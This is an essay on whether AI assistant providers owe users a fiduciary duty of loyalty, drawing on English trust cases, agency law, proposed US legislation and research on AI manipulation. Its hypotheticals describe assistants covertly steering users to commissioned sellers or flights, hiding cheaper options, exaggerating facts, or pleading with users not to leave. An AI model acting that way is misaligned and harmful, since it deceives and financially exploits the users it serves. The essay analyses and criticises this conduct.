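# Manipulation and engagement optimization as breaches of an AI assistant's duty of loyalty

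## The duty of loyalty and the parties to an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer a person's questions and, increasingly, to act on that person's behalf by booking, ordering and paying for things. The company that provides the assistant may have its own interest in which option the person ends up with. The law has long dealt with the same conflict of interest in trustees and solicitors by imposing a duty of loyalty. They must use their discretion over another person's affairs for that person's benefit, not their own or a third party's.

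*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of how an assistant could fall short of that duty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, but buys it for $450 because the assistant's company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item under budget and may never learn of the lower offer.

This assistant is good by the usual standards, since companies mostly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it did the task and caused no visible harm. A human buying agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty, because the whole benefit of the bargain belonged to the client. An assistant can therefore be helpful and still be disloyal. Whether AI companies legally owe this duty is contested, but its content is old and fairly settled.

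### User, operator and developer

Any conversation with an AI assistant involves three parties: the user, who talks to the assistant and relies on its answers; the developer, who trains the model; and the operator, who deploys the assistant and instructs it. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A travel site that builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model is only an operator. "Provider" here means whichever of the developer and operator controls the feature at issue.

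The developer influences the assistant through training. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of documents. The developer then trains it on examples of preferred answers, and after that on scores from a second model, which has learned from human or AI judgments. This last stage makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely, and the model will tend to favour them in every product that runs on it. In another example from Riedl and Desai, an agent must buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers of identical machines. It chooses the more expensive seller because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty and the agent's training favoured such pledges. The user pays more for a value that the developer chose, even though nobody earns a commission.

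The operator controls the assistant through the system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before the user's words and that the user normally cannot see. Models give these instructions priority over the user's. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranked OpenAI's own platform-level instructions first, then the operator's, then the user's. It also approved of an assistant refusing to discuss a competitor's product and offering to describe the operator's own. That seems fair enough when the user knows that the assistant represents a shop. But if a shopping platform offers the assistant to shoppers as an agent that buys for them, a similar instruction makes it work for the platform instead.

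The company that runs the app usually also controls the assistant's memory and interface. Memory consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software feeds back to the model. The interface is everything around the text, such as the order of the options, the default button and the notifications. The user controls little beyond their own messages and the settings the company offers. Even if neither training nor the system prompt biases the model, the app can therefore still display only partner sellers.

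It makes more sense to look for the duty of loyalty in the provider than in the software, because the interest that competes with the user's is ordinarily the provider's. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, observe that an AI system presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more cautious and finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest. He adds that private companies build the most advanced agents for profit.

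### No conflict, no profit

In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that call for single-minded loyalty, to the exclusion of the fiduciary's own interests. The case concerned commissions that lenders paid to car dealers, and the court held that the dealers had given no such undertaking. Fiduciaries are bound by two strict rules. They must not put themselves in a position where their own interest conflicts with their duty (the no-conflict rule), and they must not profit from their position (the no-profit rule). Either is allowed if the other person gives fully informed consent.

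The rules overlap, and in *Phipps v Boardman* the House of Lords treated the no-profit rule as part of the wider rule against conflicts. Keeping them apart is still useful, as an example from Riedl and Desai shows. You send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. You have what you asked for at the price you named, but the agent must still hand over the $1,000.

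In the example of the $450 seller, if the assistant's operator is a fiduciary, it breaches the no-conflict rule once it lets the assistant choose between sellers while one of them is paying for preference, even when that seller is the cheapest. The commission falls under the no-profit rule, and would do so even if both sellers had charged $425 and the user had lost nothing. A company can still earn money under both rules. A subscription fee, for example, is an authorised profit if the user has knowingly agreed to pay it.

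Two English cases show how strict the duty of loyalty is. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a lease of this kind gave him no goods to seize for unpaid rent and a child could not bind himself by contract. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor expressly declined to find fraud, but still ordered the trustee to assign the lease to the child and account for the profits since the renewal. He conceded that this might seem hard, since the trustee was the one person in the world who could not have the lease. He reasoned that if trustees could take a lease whenever a landlord refused the beneficiary, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

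The House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), usually cited as *Boardman v Phipps*, concerned shares that the trust did not want, whereas the trustee in *Keech* took something his beneficiary had wanted. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Boardman, the trust's solicitor, thought the remedy was to buy control. Fox, an accountant and the most active of the three trustees, said he would not consider the trustees buying the shares under any circumstances. Boardman and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, then bought 14,567 shares with their own money, which delighted Fox. According to Oxford University Press's guidance on the case, Boardman had also written to the beneficiaries about his plans, and nobody objected.

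The takeover succeeded, and the trust's shares and the two buyers' shares rose in value. Tom's elder brother John, another beneficiary, sued for his share of the buyers' profit and won in three courts. The two men had to account for the profit even though, as LawProf's *Boardman v Phipps [1967] 2 AC 46* sets out, they had acted in good faith and meant the reorganisation to benefit the trust's holding.

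Many lawyers find the result unfair, and the House of Lords itself was divided, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). The appellants had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they served. They called the rule old-fashioned and at times excessively harsh, and asked for a new defence for people who could have made the same profit without any breach. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, in the leading judgment, explained that the rule exists to deter people from giving in to temptation, and that it deters them because they will inevitably have to hand over the profit. Courts can soften the outcome by letting the fiduciary keep some payment for their work and skill.

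A provider that took money from sellers might say that it honestly thought its partners gave better service, and that users who bought from them were satisfied. After *Keech* and *Boardman*, neither claim is a defence, even if true. This strictness has a practical rationale that also applies fairly well to assistants. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who counts among the common features of fiduciary relationships that the client would find it too costly to monitor the fiduciary. A user who cannot read an assistant's system prompt is in that position.

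### Informed consent, care and candour

Consent gives the provider a defence, but it takes more than a ticked box. *Hopcraft* requires disclosure of all material facts, followed by fully informed consent, and what counts as full disclosure depends on the circumstances. Some of the car buyers in that case had learned only that the dealer might receive a commission of unspecified size. In *Boardman*, one trustee's approval and the beneficiaries' silence did not protect the defendants, where a second trustee, the testator's widow, was over eighty, suffered from senility and took no active part in the trust.

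In the shopping example, the material facts would plausibly include the existence of the deal and its effect on the choice, here the omission of the $425 offer. A sentence about "commercial partners" in the terms of use discloses neither. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone is enough. They argue that a company allowed to keep its conflicts as long as it declares them will tend to bury the declarations in terms that nobody reads. If the law forbids that, the notices become so common that people dismiss them, as happened with privacy notices in Europe. Their criteria for a loyal assistant therefore call first for removing clear conflicts by design. The system should prominently indicate any that remain, and users or auditors should be able to inspect its goals. This is stricter than the law, which lets a fiduciary keep any conflict to which the client has properly agreed.

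The duty of loyalty is related to but distinct from the duties of care and candour. The duty of care concerns competence. An assistant that buys an item for $450 because its search missed a cheaper seller has been careless, but no competing interest influenced the purchase. Candour is the duty to accurately tell the other person the facts that bear on their decision, whether or not there is a conflict of interest.

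Boine repeats an example from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards that shows how loyalty differs from care. The retailer Target learned that pregnant customers disliked coupons that revealed it had inferred they were pregnant. It kept sending the coupons, but scattered them among offers for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Hartzog and Richards see no failure of care here. They see a clear failure of loyalty, because the company used what it knew about its customers for its own benefit, to get them into the habit of shopping there.

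The duty of candour is harder to apply to software. American agency law requires agents to pass on material facts that they know or should know, and Kolt points out that nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows". This is less of a problem when the hidden fact is a commercial deal, because the company that signed it knows about it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and loyalty

Every adviser influences people, and that is mostly what advisers are for. A doctor who explains what smoking does to the lungs gives the patient reasons to weigh, which is persuasion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that gets around a person's capacity to decide by exploiting weaknesses in it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the European Union's AI law should define its terms,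 describes hidden influence as the most influential definition in the field, but warns against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy. Influence tends to be more manipulative the more covert it is, but there are exceptions. One may be a companion app that begs a departing user not to leave it lonely, since the plea is open but still exploits a weakness. A workable definition of manipulation is therefore influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness, and that does not work by giving the person reasons to weigh.

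Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), break the notion into four marks, namely incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives get the most exact treatment. The tool is a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the system's decision (D) and one for its objective (U). A system has what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over some variable X if changing X is a means to the objective, and on the graph this requires a path

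D → X → U.

Let D be the assistant's answer, X the user's belief about which seller is best, and U the commission. D can affect U through X, so the system stands to gain from shifting the belief. The incentive also depends on the system's power. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one with little effect on them probably won't.

A system counts as having intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it has no human-like mind. This separates a systematic pattern from a fluke. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is whether the person ends up worse off. Later definitions keep parts of this list. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions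 or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user.

The $450 purchase has at least three of the marks of manipulation: the company gains, the user is unaware, and the user is $25 poorer. If a system prompt told the assistant to favour the seller, intent is not hard to find either. But whether the purchase counts as manipulation depends on how the influence worked on the user, and this does not settle whether the assistant was loyal. To judge loyalty, we have to know whose interest shaped the influence.

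If U in the graph is the user's own saving instead of the commission, the path from the answer through the user's belief to the objective is still there, because an assistant whose objective is to save people money also has to change their minds. Loyalty depends on whose objective is at the end of the path, so an incentive to influence someone is not a fault in itself.

The two faults can come apart in both directions. Imagine that the assistant does not buy, but only recommends the $450 seller, and gives two reasons: delivery is faster and the warranty is longer. Both are true, and the user can weigh them. If the commission decided which seller received the favourable reasons, the advice is disloyal without a single manipulative sentence in it. Now imagine a health assistant that exaggerates a statistic to frighten a user into giving up cigarettes, as the user has asked for help to do. The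 method is manipulative and a failure of candour, but no rival interest shaped it. (One might reply that serving people includes respecting their judgment, in which case some well-meant manipulation would be disloyal too. That seems right to me-

dical ethicists, who count respect for a patient's own decisions among a doctor's duties.)

Because of this difference, evidence of manipulation is found in an answer's wording and its effect on the user, while evidence of disloyalty is found in the contracts with sellers, training targets and system prompts behind the answer.

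### From information fiduciaries to AI agents

The proposal to hold technology companies to fiduciary standards predates today's AI assistants and first concerned data. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people must give them sensitive information and trust the companies not to use it against them. He thought their duties should be narrower than a doctor's, since people expect such companies to make money from data. The underlying idea, which Boine quotes from a later passage by Balkin, is that clients depend on a service, know much less than its providers and cannot easily monitor them.

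Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to what companies' systems recommend and do, rather than to what companies do with data. When Siri and Alexa were the familiar examples, they called an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts users' interests first. This definition gives designers a goal they can meet to varying degrees, whereas the legal rules are prohibitions. The researchers also hoped that loyalty would attract buyers, and considered ways to achieve it, from market pressure to strong regulation.

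Boine then distinguished disloyal companies from disloyal systems more clearly than the earlier proposals had. A company may want something its users do not. Separately, a model may acquire a goal in training that nobody chose, as when an image classifier learns to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Only the first is a conflict of interest in the traditional sense.

An AI assistant is much closer to a human agent when it spends a user's money. Kolt takes his rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American law. They prohibit an agent from taking a material benefit from transactions on the principal's behalf, supporting an adverse party, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. He sees reason to want an overarching duty of this kind for AI agents because users may not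 know that a conflict exists and cannot write instructions that foresee every occasion on which an agent might act against them. Kolt concedes that translating the duty into software is difficult and that, on some level, the task is the AI alignment problem of getting a system to pursue its users' actual goals. Riedl and Desai would nonetheless make loyalty to the user a separate value in training, limited only by the law.

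## When a provider owes its users loyalty

A shop that charges $450 for something a rival sells for $425 has wronged nobody. The purchase in Riedl and Desai's example was wrong only if the assistant's company owed the user loyalty. Trustees and solicitors owe loyalty because of the office they hold. AI companies hold no such office, so anyone who calls them fiduciaries has to explain what else gives them that duty.

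### An undertaking made through design

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) starts from three features of the relationship between users and developers. First, developers have continuing discretionary control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and their decisions affect users' mental health, judgment, time and attention. Second, users are vulnerable to those decisions because they cannot see the training data or the evaluations. They can change settings, withhold information or leave, but none of this protects them from a choice the developer made for its own reasons. Third, users rely on the developer more as they share information, build up a history and fit the assistant to their habits.

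Lange does not think this is enough to make the developer a fiduciary. Employers have discretion over things that matter a great deal to their employees, but the law does not treat them as their employees' fiduciaries. Similarly, users rely on their email provider and are vulnerable to it. The provider holds years of their messages, they cannot inspect how it handles those messages, and switching providers is a chore. Yet few people would say that it must put each user's interests before its own.

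Trustees and agents are fiduciaries because they belong to a legal category that carries fiduciary duties, while other people become fiduciaries because of the facts of a particular relationship. AI developers fit no existing category, so Lange argues from the facts. In his view, the decisive fact is an undertaking, which is an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies.

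Lange finds this commitment in the product's design rather than in any contract. An assistant built for advice, support or companionship is attentive, constant and apparently concerned for the user, and every exchange encourages the user to rely on it. The company chose and maintains those traits and can change them on its own, whereas doctors and teachers cannot on their own change the terms of their relationships with patients and students. On this argument, a company that designs a product to act as if it is on the user's side has committed itself to being on the user's side, even if its terms of use deny it.

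The undertaking is stronger if the assistant's purpose invites trust, if it encourages users to disclose a lot and personalise it, and if the company designed it for long and continuous use. Fiduciary status is all or nothing. Once a deployment crosses the threshold, the company owes all four duties on Lange's list (loyalty, care, good faith and candour). The strength of the undertaking determines only how much each duty requires.

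The most doubtful step is inferring a commitment from an attentive manner. A hotel receptionist can be attentive and still recommend the hotel's own restaurant. The car dealers in *Hopcraft* even arranged loans for their customers without undertaking to be loyal to them. Friendliness shows at most that a company wants users to trust it. The product's purpose is better evidence of a commitment. Someone who sells personal advice about debt is offering to exercise judgment for the customer, and a hidden interest defeats the point of buying the advice. The threshold is also vague, because the three factors come in degrees and Lange does not state how much of each is enough.

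His argument is also a moral one. He uses "duty" to mean a consideration weighty enough to require changes inside companies, and he sets aside individual legal remedies. Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't settle whether a court would hold a developer liable.

### When the assistant's own words create the duty

Common-law courts have long found fiduciary relationships in new settings by examining the facts. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that they can do the same for AI now, without legislation. Marks would have courts look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it.

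Conversation is the biggest difference between AI and older products. Suppose a budgeting assistant tells a worried user, "I'm only here to look after your money." Nobody at the company wrote or approved that sentence. Marks argues that the system's speech alone can create the duty of loyalty, and that the duty falls on the deployer, the company that offers the system to the user.

A transcript like this is firmer evidence of an undertaking than a warm manner is. But a user can get a language model to profess almost anything. Marks responds by placing systems along a spectrum. At one end, companies deliberately market products in roles that doctors, lawyers or advisers have traditionally filled. At the other, users project onto a system an authority that it never claimed. Whether a duty exists, and who bears it, depends on where the system falls. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a devoted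 family lawyer can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it, because he assigned it the role.

The duty covers only the role the system takes on. A company whose chatbot answers medical questions does not become the user's doctor, and users may reasonably expect less of it than of a doctor. Within that role, loyalty would forbid the company from self-dealing, taking kickbacks or exploiting users' emotional reliance. The company would also owe users care and confidentiality.

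A company might answer that its terms of use disclaim any such role. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three models of the relationship that the lawyer Diana Stern had outlined and that participants discussed at a Stanford workshop in April 2025. A provider can act as a fiduciary, as a contractor whose duties depend on an agreed scope of work, or as a technology provider that supplies a tool and leaves the risk with the user. Marks argues that a company should not be able to call itself a technology provider in its terms of use while its product wins the kind of trust that people give a fiduciary. He regards this as the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent.

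His objection is to boilerplate, so it seems not to apply to a company that makes its role plain in the product. If an assistant opens by explaining that it sells the bank's own loans, and then behaves accordingly, the user has no reason to expect loyalty. Unlike a clause that nobody reads, the explanation changes what the user reasonably believes.

### Courts or Congress

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that AI companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty but that judges are unlikely to impose one. Its reason is that agency law requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and users do not control AI companies in this way. The software cannot be the agent either, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment.

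This is a good objection to relying on agency law, but fiduciary law is wider than agency. The child in *Keech* did not control the trustee, who still owed him loyalty. Marks and Lange both rely on the wider inquiry into the facts of a relationship, which does not require control. But a court making that inquiry decides about one product after one lawsuit, so a company designing the next product cannot be sure what it will owe, whereas a statute could set out its duties in advance.

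Genasci Smith and colleagues would model the statute on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US law on workplace pensions, which makes an entity a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A developer or deployer would owe loyalty only when an agent it controlled acted with authority that a user had delegated, and only within that delegation. It would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and it could not steer users toward its own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermined the users' interests. It would need informed consent to use data from the task for other purposes, and the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

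The proposed rule on steering is milder than the no-conflict rule. In the brief's example, a travel agent program reserves an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. If the affiliated hotel had been the best and cheapest available, the proposed rule would have allowed the booking, whereas a traditional fiduciary would still have needed the user's consent to the commission.

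The statute would also leave out many cases. If an assistant persuades someone to buy something and she orders it herself, the assistant has arguably exercised no delegated authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the statute would not cover ordinary shopping at first.

### Shareholders, scale and contract

Some critics reject the fiduciary model altogether. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argue against Balkin's proposal to apply it to online platforms. Lange sorts the objections in this debate into structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label will displace stronger measures.

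Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by selling access to users' attention, a duty to put users first conflicts with those duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. These examples show that a company can owe both, but some business models might not survive it. A subscription-funded assistant could probably comply without much trouble, whereas one funded by sellers' commissions might have to find another source of income. A fiduciary lawyer would not see that as a reason to drop the duty, since a solicitor who can only stay in business by taking money from the other side also has to find other work.

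Marks answers the critics differently. He agrees that the information-fiduciary proposal never took hold in law, but he thinks this is because platforms lack features that fiduciary law has always required. A social network doesn't carry out a defined purpose for each user, users delegate little to it, and they aren't vulnerable to it in the way people are to an adviser they trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and so cultivate the features that social networks lack.

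Enforcing the duty at scale is a harder problem. "Act in the user's interest" is a vague instruction for a company with millions of users who want different things, and private lawsuits are a weak way to enforce it. Lange proposes requiring internal measures that an outsider can check, such as independent review of training, written reasons for decisions that affect users, and a separation between the staff responsible for engagement and the staff who design the assistant's behaviour. He concedes that he has not worked out what a developer should do when its users' interests conflict.

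The last worry is that a company that calls itself a fiduciary may look sufficiently regulated, and political pressure for competition or privacy law may fade. Lange offers his account as a complement to such laws, and Genasci Smith and colleagues pair the duty with federal privacy legislation and mandatory incident reporting. Legislators may still treat the duty as a substitute for these measures.

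Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel raise a different kind of objection in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993). In their view, fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over the matter. This seems to help AI companies, because parties can usually replace a default term, and the terms of use might do so.

Lange leaves this dispute open and insists only that the duties go beyond the terms the parties actually agreed to. A stronger reply works within the contract view by considering what a user and a shopping assistant's provider would have agreed to if they had discussed secret commissions. Hardly any user would accept them, at least not without a lower price, so the default is loyalty. The provider can negotiate an exception, but that requires something like a bargain, and a clause the user never saw is poor evidence of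 one. The two views still differ about users who knowingly waive all these protections. The contract view would generally hold them to the waiver, while Lange and Marks put more weight on how the product treats them afterward.

### The loyalty clause in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. The bill would write part of the duty of loyalty into US law. It would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers the right to appoint an AI agent to shop, post and manage accounts there for them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees truly independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms, since they could find the best deals and help people get past manipulative designs, but this depends on the agents acting in their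 users' interests.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) bars a "custodial user agent", its term for the appointed software, from acting in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The agent also may not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. A summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls these obligations "fiduciary-like".

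The description is fair, because the clause is more lenient than the traditional duty in one respect and stricter in another. It requires a detriment to the user, which *Boardman* did not, but no contract, terms of service or even user consent can waive the agent's duties.

The draft also has a gap because it forbids a benefit to the agent, which it defines as software, but commissions go to companies. Read literally, the clause would not cover the $450 purchase. The rule on reasonable expectations would probably prohibit it, since a user who appoints a buying agent expects the lower price and the draft disregards any contrary terms of service. The company behind the agent must take reasonable measures to keep it compliant and is responsible for a pattern or practice of violations.

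Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It is not law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending in that committee. The firm says the introduced bill still contains non-waivable duties, including one against self-dealing, but does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

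### What an operator may instruct

Operators also have a claim to an assistant's loyalty. A shoe salesperson owes loyalty to the shop, and customers know it. It is not obvious why the shop's chatbot should be different.

Every operator has to restrict a general model to make a product out of it, and these restrictions are often compatible with loyalty to users. A bank may not want its assistant to write poems, and an airline has no duty to advertise another airline's fares. These restrictions limit the help users get, but users can look elsewhere as long as the assistant makes clear that there is something it will not do. Other instructions exploit the user's trust. An operator might tell the assistant to recommend a partner's product as if that were its independent judgment, to deny that a cheaper option exists, or to quote a higher price to a user who has mentioned her savings.

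A rough test of whether an instruction is disloyal is whether it would still work if the user could read it. "Discuss only our own shoes" would still work, but "Call our partner's shoes the best choice whatever the customer needs" would not, because it depends on the customer mistaking a sales pitch for advice. Loyalty also depends on where the instruction is used. "Mention the more expensive model first" is ordinary salesmanship in a shop, and most customers would not mind it, but in the system prompt of a personal shopping agent it works against the person who appointed the agent.

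Developers publish limits of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets operators restrict and adjust what the model does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator instructs, the model should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and should not manipulate them against their own interests. The refusal to discuss a competitor's product, which OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec approved, would also be acceptable under Anthropic's constitution because it is a restriction.

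These documents are company policies that the companies can rewrite, but they may still matter to the argument about undertakings. A developer that publicly assures users that no operator can use its model against them has nearly made an express commitment to people with whom it may have no contract.

### Three deployments

The first example is a retailer's chatbot that carries the retailer's name and introduces itself as a sales assistant. Nothing in its purpose or presentation suggests that it acts for the shopper, and most visits are short. The retailer therefore owes the shopper honesty but not loyalty. It may instruct the bot to sell only the retailer's stock and to favour profitable lines, but it may not instruct the bot to lie, because US consumer law already forbids deceptive practices in commerce. If another company developed the model, that company owes the retailer whatever their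 contract provides. It also owes the shopper no loyalty, because neither company has offered any.

The label helps only while the bot's conduct matches it. If the bot tells a shopper that it will find her the best deal anywhere, Marks's argument applies, and the retailer may have acquired a duty even though it didn't write that promise itself. Some retailers' agents already do more than sell. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products that Amazon does not stock from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. A shopper who sends an agent to another store is asking it to buy on her behalf, much as a client asks a human buyer, and she can't tell from Amazon's name on the app whose interest decides the purchase.

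A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months is a stronger case for the duty. Lange thinks such an assistant ordinarily meets all three of his factors once the user has written custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context. If one company is both developer and operator, that company owes every part of the duty. It may not let a partner's payment influence its recommendations without the user's informed consent, and it must notify the user of important changes.

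Some unwelcome changes breach a duty other than loyalty. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back on requests more often, for users' own good, although it expects to lose engagement. The developer announces the change and explains why, but overrides settings that some users had chosen. This is not disloyal, since the developer gains nothing, but Lange calls it a breach of good faith because the users never authorised the developer to decide what was good for them.

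When the developer and operator are different companies, Lange assigns the duties according to control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith in that work. If the companies share control, they share the duties. Under this rule, an operator that writes a commission into the system prompt is in breach, as is a developer that trains the model to prefer certain sellers.

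Lange holds that control does not make anyone a fiduciary without an undertaking, and it is hard to show that a developer has given one to users who may never have heard of it. Marks places the duty on the deployer. The law firm ZwillGen writes in *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), its analysis of AI in professional services, that developers currently have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users, while a wealth manager or healthcare provider that deploys the model does. Lange could reply that the attentive manner he treats as an undertaking comes largely from training, so the developer helped to make that undertaking. This reply is plausible for a developer that sells its model as a personal adviser, but weaker for one that sells a general model to anyone.

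A statute could make a provider a fiduciary even without a one-to-one relationship with each user. ZwillGen points out that ERISA does this for a pension plan's service provider, to the extent that the provider has discretion over the plan's assets. A similar rule could cover a developer whose system decides what happens to users' money.

Companion apps, which people use as a friend or partner, invite reliance most openly. Lange concludes that their providers owe the same duties as the provider of a productivity assistant, but that care and candour require more of them. Marks's central prohibition would be on exploiting emotional reliance. The company can still give the character a temper or a troubled past, since the user came for a fiction, but it may not have the character plead with a user who is trying to cancel. Such a plea usually serves the company's interest. Whose interest it serves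 is a better test than whether the instruction would hold up if users read it, because the plea can work even on users who know about the instruction.

An app company that licenses its model from a developer still writes the persona, decides what the character remembers and sends the notifications, so it bears most of the duty. The developer owes loyalty in its training choices if it has offered the model for companionship, and it can refuse to supply operators that break its published limits. If the app company instead takes a freely downloadable model, retrains it and runs it on its own servers, the original developer has no continuing control, and the app company would plausibly bear the whole duty.

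Both legislative proposals largely leave out companions that only talk. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require a delegated task, and Warner's draft covers only agents that users authorise to act on large platforms. A user who wanted to hold a companion's maker to a duty of loyalty would need a court to accept an argument like Marks's.

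## Persuading users toward choices the operator favours

An operator that earns money when users choose a particular product can influence an assistant's answers in several ways, which differ mainly in how much evidence they leave.

### How a commercial preference reaches the answer

The easiest way for an operator to steer users toward the choices it favours is through the system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to lines such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". An operator can add or delete such a line in a minute, but anyone who obtains the prompt while the line is there can read it.

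Bias in search ranking is harder to spot because the system prompt would show no sign of it. An assistant rarely knows a shop's whole catalogue, so it sends a query to a search tool and chooses from the few items that come back. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an experimental bookshop in which each search of 5,495 titles gave the model five. If an operator's search tool lifts a partner's product into the results, or leaves out a cheaper rival, the model can compare what it receives fairly and still give biased advice.

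A developer can also reward a model during training for favouring a partner, until the model does so without instruction. The evidence is in the training data and scoring rules, which the developer usually keeps private. Both experiments relied on prompts, so they did not test this kind of training.

Finally, an assistant that acts for its user calls outside programs, such as another company's flight search. The owner of such a program can put a paid result among the ordinary ones, possibly without the assistant's operator knowing.

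Whether influence is disloyal also depends on who is behind it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish paid advertising from a platform's preference for its own products, and both from tampering by outsiders, such as a seller who writes a product description designed to sway the model. Tampering gives the provider no conflict of interest, so a provider that gains nothing when a seller fools its assistant may have been careless but has not been disloyal.

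Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends x after a commercial change π, such as a line added to the system prompt. The second is the chance without that change. If an assistant recommends a partner's flight in 80 of 100 conversations with the line and 30 of 100 without it, the influence is 50 percentage points. The formula has no term for harm, so the influence can be large even if the partner's flight is as good as the alternative. This fits the duty of loyalty, which doesn't depend on harm either.

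### The $1,350 flight

Suppose a company sells a personal travel assistant and advertises that it works for the traveller. A woman who has used it for a year asks for the best flight from New York to Mumbai. Two comparable flights each have one stop and arrive at similar times. One costs $600, and the other costs $1,350 and earns the company a 10% commission, or $135, from the airline. The woman books the $1,350 flight after the assistant recommends it, praises the airline, and mentions neither the commission nor the cheaper flight.

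If the earlier argument about undertakings is right, the company owed her loyalty because it offered to exercise judgment on her behalf and she reasonably relied on the offer. It also had a conflict of interest, since it earned $135 from the flight she bought and nothing from the other, which was $750 cheaper. That conflict arose before she typed anything, when the company let the assistant choose between paying and non-paying airlines. The company did not disclose the commission, so she could not consent to it. It therefore broke both the no-conflict rule and the no-profit rule.

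Some changes to these facts leave the result as it was. If both flights cost $600, she loses nothing and the commission falls to $60, but the company still let a payment influence a choice it was making for her. It may still have to hand over the commission. (The statute that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would be more lenient here.)

It doesn't help the company either if she enjoys the flight and gives the assistant five stars. In *Boardman*, the buyers had to account for their profit even though Fox was delighted with the purchase. The user's satisfaction would count for more if she had approved the booking after learning of the commission and the $600 flight.

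A "Sponsored" label next to the flight probably doesn't change the result either. *Hopcraft* requires disclosure of all material facts, and the label discloses only that the airline paid for something. It omits that the payment affected the recommendation and that a comparable flight costs less than half as much, both of which are material.

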